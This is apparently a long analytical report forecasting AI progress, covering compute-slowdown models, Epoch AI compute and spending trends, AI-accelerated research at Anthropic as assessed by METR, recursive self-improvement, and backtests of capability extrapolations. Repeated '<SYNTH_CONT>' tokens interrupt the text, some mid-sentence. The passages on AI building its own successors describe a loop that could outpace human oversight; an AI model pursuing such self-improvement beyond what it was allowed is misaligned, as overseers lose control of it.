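Ho and colleagues note that algorithmic progress alone could add about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stood still. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this dependence into a model of METR's time horizon.

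In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. A grows according to an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

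growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If E stays fixed, A keeps rising, the fraction shrinks and progress fades towards zero. Steady progress needs the top and bottom of the fraction to grow equally fast, so that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. This is the steady state:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The system returns to it by itself, because when A runs ahead, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and slows A's growth.

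The horizon's own growth rate is γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A), where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a company splits its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate, g, and the result is

growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A forecaster then needs only the ratio of the two past growth rates, not separate estimates of γ, λ and β. The most data is available for OpenAI, where research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so each doubling of compute came with about one doubling of the horizon.

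The model treats compute as the only input to research, so it rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms should lie on a straight line on a plot of log horizon against log training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

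With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, one slope shared by all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell a little short of the line. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the big models had too little data for their size. Correcting for that raised the 91% to 95%.

The line covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is based on two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't call it decisive. They point out that any other theory with a constant γ would pass the same test. The test holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence about the research equation, the part that makes algorithmic progress depend on compute.

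Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. Ho and colleagues' k for Llama 3.1, converted into horizons with their own formula, gives 3.69 × 0.12 = 0.44. That is close to the first estimate, but the two older Llama families give 0.66 and 0.74. If those are nearer the truth, training compute matters more than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

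Whitfill and colleagues also worked backwards to estimate algorithmic progress of 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Ho and colleagues' factor of 20 for Llama 3.1 is higher mostly because they used models since 2023, while Whitfill and colleagues used METR's slower trend since 2019.

### Month-long tasks in 2029 or 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their path for future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the computing power a dollar buys would keep improving as fast as it had since 2018. On this path, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterward.

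If growth in computing power slows, one-month tasks at 50% success arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success they arrive seven years behind the trend line. The delay is longer for milestones that require higher success rates or longer tasks, because more progress is still needed when the slowdown begins. For example, if the trend's growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 slips by one year and one due in 2032 slips by four.

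This forecast extends the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025, which is already out of date. METR's estimate for models since 2023 puts the one-month horizon in September 2027, before the projected slowdown. The slowdown would then barely delay month-long tasks at 50% success, but it would still delay later milestones.

In one of two variations, Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, because the largest models in their test had fallen short of the line. This curve fits the two families slightly better, explaining 97% of the variation, and it delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. They conclude that the main forecast understates the delay if returns diminish at all. But the history of the trend counts against this version. With steady compute growth, a falling γ should have slowed the growth of time horizons, and instead that growth sped up.

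The other variation adds human researchers, whose number also drives algorithmic progress:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × ((1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of staff)

Whitfill and colleagues put α at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. Labour has most of the weight in the research equation but changes the result little, because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute. The result would be different if AI systems counted as staff.

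### Halving the growth of compute

If training compute grew 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, it would double every eleven months instead of every five and a half. Ho and colleagues' equation gives a yearly rate for this case once we assume what happens to b.

| Case | From compute | From algorithms | Raw units a year | Index points a year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as before | 0.253 | 0.297 | 0.55 | 13 | 4.1 months |
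| Growth halved, algorithms carry on | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.42 | 10 | 5.3 months |
| Growth halved, algorithms follow compute | 0.126 | 0.149 | 0.28 | 6.5 | 8.2 months |

Over three years, the three cases add 39, 30 and 20 index points. The last two, the slowdown cases, assume the same compute but differ by 10 points, which is twice the textbook margin of error for a three-year forecast.

Past trends cannot show which is right, because compute and algorithms improved together and almost any split of the progress between them fits the data. This problem led Ho and colleagues to use model families.

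The 2024 break, when Ho and colleagues' yearly rate rose from 0.35 units to 0.69, is a partial exception. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, about five times a year. If compute added 0.25 units a year throughout, algorithms' contribution jumped from 0.10 to 0.44 with no matching jump in training compute, which is evidence against strict proportionality. Proportionality could still hold if algorithmic progress depends more on compute for experiments than on compute for training runs, because the supply of chips surged in 2023, just before the break. The timing fits that explanation, but a single episode is weak evidence for it.

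Algorithms could also depend on compute in a second way, because some improvements pay off only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two such changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. They are the move from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. If this is right, much of the progress that Ho and colleagues' method counts as algorithmic depended on growing compute, and those gains would shrink if compute stopped growing. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), estimates like k would then measure the returns to compute but not the returns to better algorithms. Researchers could test for this by training models of several sizes with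 old and new methods and checking whether the gap widens with size.

How far research can continue without extra compute also depends on whether labour can replace it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this with two models and gets opposite answers. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but they hardly substitute for each other in the alternative, which allows for the rising cost of experiments at the frontier. The data on research compute and wages are limited, so the result depends on which kind of experiment one thinks matters.

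An actual slowdown would settle the question, but that would take closer to two years than one. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, algorithmic progress moves halfway to its new rate in about 0.69/(λ × growth rate of E) years. With an illustrative λ of 1, that takes eleven months after the halving. After one year, the two slowdown cases would be about 1.5 index points apart, close to the typical error of a single score, which is about 1.4 points. After two years, they would be about 4.4 points apart.

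### Compute growth in late 2026

Compute can mean the amount in one training run, the total that a company uses, or the world's supply of chips, and these have been growing at different rates. Epoch AI's estimates are:

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
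| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× |

Sales of new computing power were growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The figure for training runs is the least certain for recent years, because Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025.

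Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because companies lengthened training runs, took a larger share of the world's chips and could shift compute from other uses to training. Each of these has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4 times a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Companies would reach that point around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute that had been growing 5 times a year would grow about 3.6 times a year.

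The larger reserve is the share of the world's chips that frontier labs don't yet use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also take larger shares, the reserve will run out sooner.

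AI companies also need chips to run their products, which leaves fewer for research. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute served users, a larger share than in 2024. Research compute, which Whitfill and colleagues' equation uses, therefore grew more slowly than the total.

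### Why growth should slow before 2030

Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy.

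Current plans fall well short of that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, and Fitzgerald considers a combined $1 trillion likely in 2027, which would be a rise of only about 37%. With chips improving by half each year, that would buy roughly twice as much computing power as in 2026, compared with recent growth of 2.5 times a year.

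OpenAI's plans point the same way, although the sums keep rising. In February 2026 it told investors to expect compute spending of about $600 billion by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from the same month with a higher total for 2026 to 2030. That total may include infrastructure that the February target left out.

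A larger spending total doesn't have to mean faster growth in compute, which is what Whitfill and colleagues use in their forecast. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple the year before. To spend a total of $856 billion over five years from that starting point, it would have to raise spending by an average of about 65% a year. Allowing for better chips, compute would then grow about 2.5 times a year, down from 4. Under the $600 billion plan, it would grow about 2.2 times a year.

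Construction adds a delay of its own. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will raise their spending in steps, waiting to see whether each generation of models earns money before they pay for the next. Each step takes longer as it gets bigger:

| Investment by one company | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | about 0 |
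| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

In its summary, Epoch AI says that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. On the old trend, a company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With longer lead times, it would get there around 2035. The post also mentions eight months per tenfold increase, with four as a plausible lower figure, so Epoch AI is more confident that lead times grow with compute than about how much they grow.

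Money is also getting tighter. The combined free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies (their income after capital spending) fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Alphabet's shares dropped more than 10% in late trading on 28 October after it reported a second quarter of negative cash flow (The Business Times, *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, 2026). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, almost 20% below its target for the quarter (*Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*, a German market report).

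Local opposition could delay data centre construction even where the money exists. In the US elections of November 2026, voters backed limits on data centres in dozens of ballot measures (Shapero, *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*). Chips and power for data centres also remain scarce, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

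### What could keep it going

The forecast of longer lead times has not done well so far. Epoch AI made it in 2025, when OpenAI's compute investment was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Spending then accelerated, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI had also cited Meta's Hyperion data centre as an example of a long lead time, expecting it in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site. Very large data centres take about two years to build, so companies have already started on much of the capacity that will arrive by late 2028.

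The way Anthropic financed its expansion is the best evidence that money need not run out soon. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, about $35 billion for Google's TPU chips and $15 billion for five data centres. Separate companies borrowed the money and own the equipment and buildings. They repay the lenders from rent that ultimately comes from Anthropic.

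Suppliers made this possible by guaranteeing much of the debt. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of it. Most of that debt carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028, about ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

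Guarantees work only while suppliers are willing to give them. Nvidia reduced its proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to under $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Epoch AI published its analysis in August, before the November sell-off in AI shares. OpenAI's finance chief said afterwards that the company would press ahead with its data-centre expansion and was raising fresh capital (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*).

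Physical limits leave more room for growth than financial ones. Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) that the supply of chips would allow a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of the decade. Epoch AI still says on its dashboard that the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre size appear set to continue through 2030, which is hard to reconcile with its own posts on lead times and on the companies' share of chips.

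The evidence for a slowdown is much stronger for 2028 onwards than for 2027. Oracle, which rents large amounts of capacity to OpenAI, expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to fall in the year that begins in June 2028, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Other companies may build more in its place, but fourfold growth would require nearly all of them to speed up at once. A complete stop is unlikely. Epoch AI points out that the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and that researchers can keep training better models with a fixed amount of compute.

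A reasonable central guess is that computing power will grow about 2.5 times a year at the end of the decade, which matches both the recent growth in chip sales and the average implied by OpenAI's largest plan. In Ho and colleagues' equation, capability would then rise by 0.45 raw units (11 index points) a year if algorithmic progress continued at its current rate, or by 0.33 (8 points) if it slowed along with computing power. The current rise is 13 points a year.

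## Faster progress from AI doing AI research

The estimate of 8 to 11 index points a year for the end of the decade assumes that algorithmic progress either continues at its current pace or slows along with compute, but it could also speed up. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a better model adds research labour. That labour improves the algorithms, which leads to a model that adds still more labour. The complete form of this loop, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

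### Whether the loop runs away or fades

In Whitfill and colleagues' research equation, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves faster with more research input and more slowly as ideas get harder to find. They estimate that for OpenAI, doubling the research input eventually yields about 0.95 extra doublings of A. Labour has a weight of 0.67 in that input, and compute for experiments has the rest.

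Suppose AI took over all the labour. Doubling A would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the extra researchers would improve A again:

return on one doubling of A = 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64 further doublings

Those 0.64 doublings lead to another 0.41, then 0.26, and so on, each round smaller than the last. The total, including the initial doubling, is about 2.8 doublings.

If the return were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and each doubling would take less time. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 70% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. Limits on chips, data or algorithmic efficiency would stop any real process before that point, but capability could rise a long way first.

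The return of 0.64 assumes that doubling A doubles the useful labour. But better algorithms make models more capable as well as cheaper to run, so doubling A might more than double the labour. If it tripled the labour, the return would be 1.01, just above the threshold of 1.

The need for experiments lowers the return. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives labour a weight of only 0.55, which brings the return down to 0.52. But compute growth from outside the loop also speeds up research, so even a loop that would fade on fixed hardware can make progress permanently faster.

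The calculation also assumes that AI can do every part of the work. If people still had to do a tenth of it, and nothing else could replace that tenth, research could speed up at most tenfold, however good the models became. Since modest changes in any of these numbers move the return from one side of 1 to the other, the equation isn't enough to determine whether the loop will run away. It does show the value of measuring how much AI helps researchers and how much that help speeds up progress.

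### How much AI speeds up researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI tools. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note from July, Kwa, who also worked on the time-horizon paper, calculated what the figure implies for research as a whole:

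researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

Uplift here means how many times more a researcher achieves with AI than without it. If coding took half of a researcher's time, the uplift is √8, or 2.83.

This formula assumes that coding and other research work can partly replace each other. Kwa varied how well they do so and found that the uplift barely changed. If they replace each other poorly, researchers must be coding 23 times as fast and spending only 17% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.75. If they replace each other well, researchers code about five times as fast and spend 83% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.91. Kwa could also rule out the extreme case in which other work strictly limits coding, because code output could then have at most doubled.

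The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In early 2025 METR randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and the tasks done with AI had somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. With AI, programmers also write software they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a display of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

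Researchers' own estimates of their gains are even harder to use. In the 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff estimated their gain at 2 times in February 2026 and 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview that spring. By October, users of its best internal model reported about 12 times, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In a broader survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work and 3 times in its speed. The two measures differ because much of the work AI speeds up has little value.

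Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold figure. It takes the figure to mean that Anthropic would do equally well without its AI tools if its technical staff did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour, which it considers very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering 1.6-fold, but overall progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of all progress.

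Kwa uses Greenblatt's weights to make the same conversion:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research 1.77-fold, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. This may be why Anthropic could say in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress, even though its engineers were producing several times more code.

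### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these estimates infer how fast models should improve from what researchers do. METR has since measured the improvement itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

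Anthropic showed them scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted material.

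The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

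Taken at face value, 1.9 means that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so the choice of method affects the estimate at least as much as the scatter in the scores does.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower in the data than it was, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

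METR says its overall estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, according to its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Most of the METR staff on the project now think the pace has roughly doubled, but the team still disagrees.

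Anthropic didn't dispute the result. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine precisely. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

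In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version gave a central estimate only just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It thought the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

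Anthropic has an obvious interest in a figure of 1.97, just below its threshold of 2, but it let METR see the private report and publish the criticism. The redactions make the cause of the acceleration harder to check than its size, because the index scores that support the size are largely public.

### Separating AI from the other causes

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

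METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Anthropic trains on more compute every year, but the old rate already reflected steady growth. Compute could have raised the rate only by growing faster, and METR saw the company's training figures and found that this did not explain the acceleration. Causes other than AI remain possible. In the research equation, faster growth in compute for experiments would also speed up algorithmic progress, as would a larger staff or better data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises METR's view that hiring, new data and research breakthroughs may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

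Interviews and surveys gave weaker support. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this will change soon. The informal Slack polls behind the twelvefold figure were very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

If compute keeps adding the same amount each year, a 1.9-fold speed-up requires algorithms to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, compute added 0.25 raw units a year before the acceleration and algorithms added 0.30, for a total of 0.55. At 1.9 times that rate, the total is 1.05, so algorithms have to add 0.79. The required factor falls to 2.5 if compute supplied 40% of the old progress instead of 46%, and it ranges from 2.3 to 2.9 across the three Llama families.

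If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone made algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, that requires a researcher uplift of 4.7, almost twice Kwa's central estimate from July. The uplift may have doubled, since the uplift staff reported doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. But Kwa applied Greenblatt's formula to the overall pace of progress, and if the formula is used that way, an uplift of 2.7 is enough. The evidence on researchers is consistent with METR's 80% figure but too imprecise to confirm it.

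### Why Epoch AI's line stayed straight

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, based on models released through June, found a steady rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's 1.9 does not necessarily contradict this, because the two measurements differ in several ways.

The first difference is whose progress they measure. Of the 13 record-setting models in Epoch AI's fit, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and only one, Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic. A company that starts behind can improve much faster than the frontier while it catches up, even if the frontier isn't accelerating. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026, because Anthropic had previously lagged on Epoch AI's index. The right comparison is therefore METR's figure for all developers, 1.4.

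Epoch AI's scores are compatible with that figure. Two lines fitted to the 13 models' scores and joined at 1 October 2025 rise 12.5 points a year before that date and 16.9 after it, a ratio of 1.35. The 90% interval for the increase in slope runs from 0.3 to 8.5 points a year, so the scores allow anything from almost no acceleration to a speedup of about 1.8 times. The date came from METR's assessment, which avoids the false alarms that can come from searching for the best break date. However, METR may have chosen October 2025 because Anthropic's scores bent there.

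METR could also include models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, after the last model in Epoch AI's fit. Adding the newer models raised the speed-up only from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The unreleased models are mainly useful for showing what kind of change took place. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

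The two indexes also use different benchmarks. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics has more influence on the strongest models' scores in Epoch AI's. AI companies have trained heavily on agentic coding, so progress there may have sped up more than progress elsewhere. Anthropic's index may be more relevant to the feedback loop, since coding is a large part of AI research, but Epoch AI's is safer to use for forecasting general capability.

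Anthropic also seems to have set the scale slightly wrong by giving a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 130 points that belong to the original. This inflates the scores but doesn't affect the speed-up, because stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the ratio of two growth rates.

### Will the acceleration compound?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when overall progress is running, or is about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling plausibly comes from AI automating that research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the results show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

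Anthropic told investors around the same time that it might meet the threshold very soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than Cotra. It finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Cotra's larger argument is that the acceleration may compound. Suppose the pace doubles whenever models gain a fixed amount of capability, say two years' worth at the old rate. At today's doubled pace, that gain takes one year. The next takes six months and the one after takes three, so the whole series fits into two years. Cotra's naive extrapolation is faster still and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The blogger thezvi thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and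 quotes a newer extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress within 12 months, which gives this argument some support. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in, and it says it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

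In the equation, a return of 0.64 produces a one-time gain in pace that levels off, which suggests a slower outcome. A doubling over one year looks much the same at first whether the return is above or below 1. The acceleration also began with causes other than AI, and extrapolating all of it assumes those causes would compound too.

Another objection is that AI doesn't speed up all kinds of work equally. Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. A commenter on Todd's article similarly argued that a junior programmer who can complete tasks lasting several weeks can't necessarily plan and lead a project lasting several years. If judgment stays with people, it will limit the pace of research more as the other work gets faster.

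The sceptics' earlier views have not held up well, though. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In spring, Todd thought Mythos Preview was more likely a fluke or the product of an unusually large training run than the start of a feedback loop. Anthropic's later models stayed on the faster trend, which makes a fluke unlikely, and METR's finding on training compute counts against the large training run as an explanation.

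There is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and moderate evidence that AI is the main cause. A single higher rate cannot establish that progress is compounding. If the return on better algorithms is above 1, Anthropic's rate should keep rising through 2027 even if its compute grows no faster than before. If the return is below 1, the rate should settle, possibly at two or three times its old level, and fall back when compute growth slows.

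## How past extrapolations turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2029, but an analyst can easily check older forecasts by hiding the later data, extending the line and comparing it with the next models' scores. This tests only whether the line predicted the scores. Even if it did, the index may not predict what models can do at work.

### A line drawn in September 2024

Ho and colleagues retrospectively extended the frontier trend for a year from the start of September 2024 and compared it with the models that followed. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that raised the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, and they attribute the error to that change of method. They deliberately chose the date when reasoning models arrived, and call it in some sense "maximally pessimistic".

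The size of the miss depends on where the line begins. The index scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough repeat of the test. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, five models set records, but the highest score rose only from 126.2 to 130.0 points. A line fitted to those five scores rises 2.3 points a year and reaches about 131 in August 2025, with a textbook 90% interval of about ±5. GPT-5, released that month, scored 150, well above the interval.

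Starting the fit one model earlier, with Meta's LLaMA-65B from February 2023, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and the forecast for August 2025 to 140, which halves the error. LLaMA-65B scored 109.7 and was never at the frontier; it counts as a record only because the data begin in January 2023. Epoch AI leaves it out and treats GPT-4 as the first frontier model in its data. Ho and colleagues' data also begin in 2023, so a low first point may partly explain why their miss was small.

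The line does much better when no new method arrives. Seven reasoning models had set records by October 2025, and a line through them rises 12.7 points a year. Six more models set records by June 2026, and all six fell inside the 90% interval for a new model. Gemini 3 Pro was almost exactly on the line and the other five were above it, GPT-5.5 Pro by the most (3.2 points, against a margin of ±4.0). So the method worked for eight months among reasoning models, though its forecasts were slightly low, but it failed badly when a new method arrived.

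Both repeats use the scores Epoch AI estimated in 2026. A forecaster at the time would have had fewer benchmarks and slightly different scores, so their forecasts could have been worse.

### Epoch AI's band in the autumn of 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 forecast is a fairer test because it came before the outcome was known. For a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, the central value was 168.8 points, with a 90% band of 165.2 to 175.0 built from 500 resampled versions of the index.

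By late November the best score was well above the central value. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 173.4 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 169.8. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, matches Fable 5.2 on the index, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

All three scores are inside the band. Fable 5.2 came out in November, when the band's upper edge rose from about 173.5 to 174.9 points, so the model scored about a point or less below the edge. Gemini 4 Carbon's score would have been inside on any date from September to the end of the forecast. The textbook interval missed Fable 5.2, which scored about 5.5 points above the line when the interval reached only about 2.5 above.

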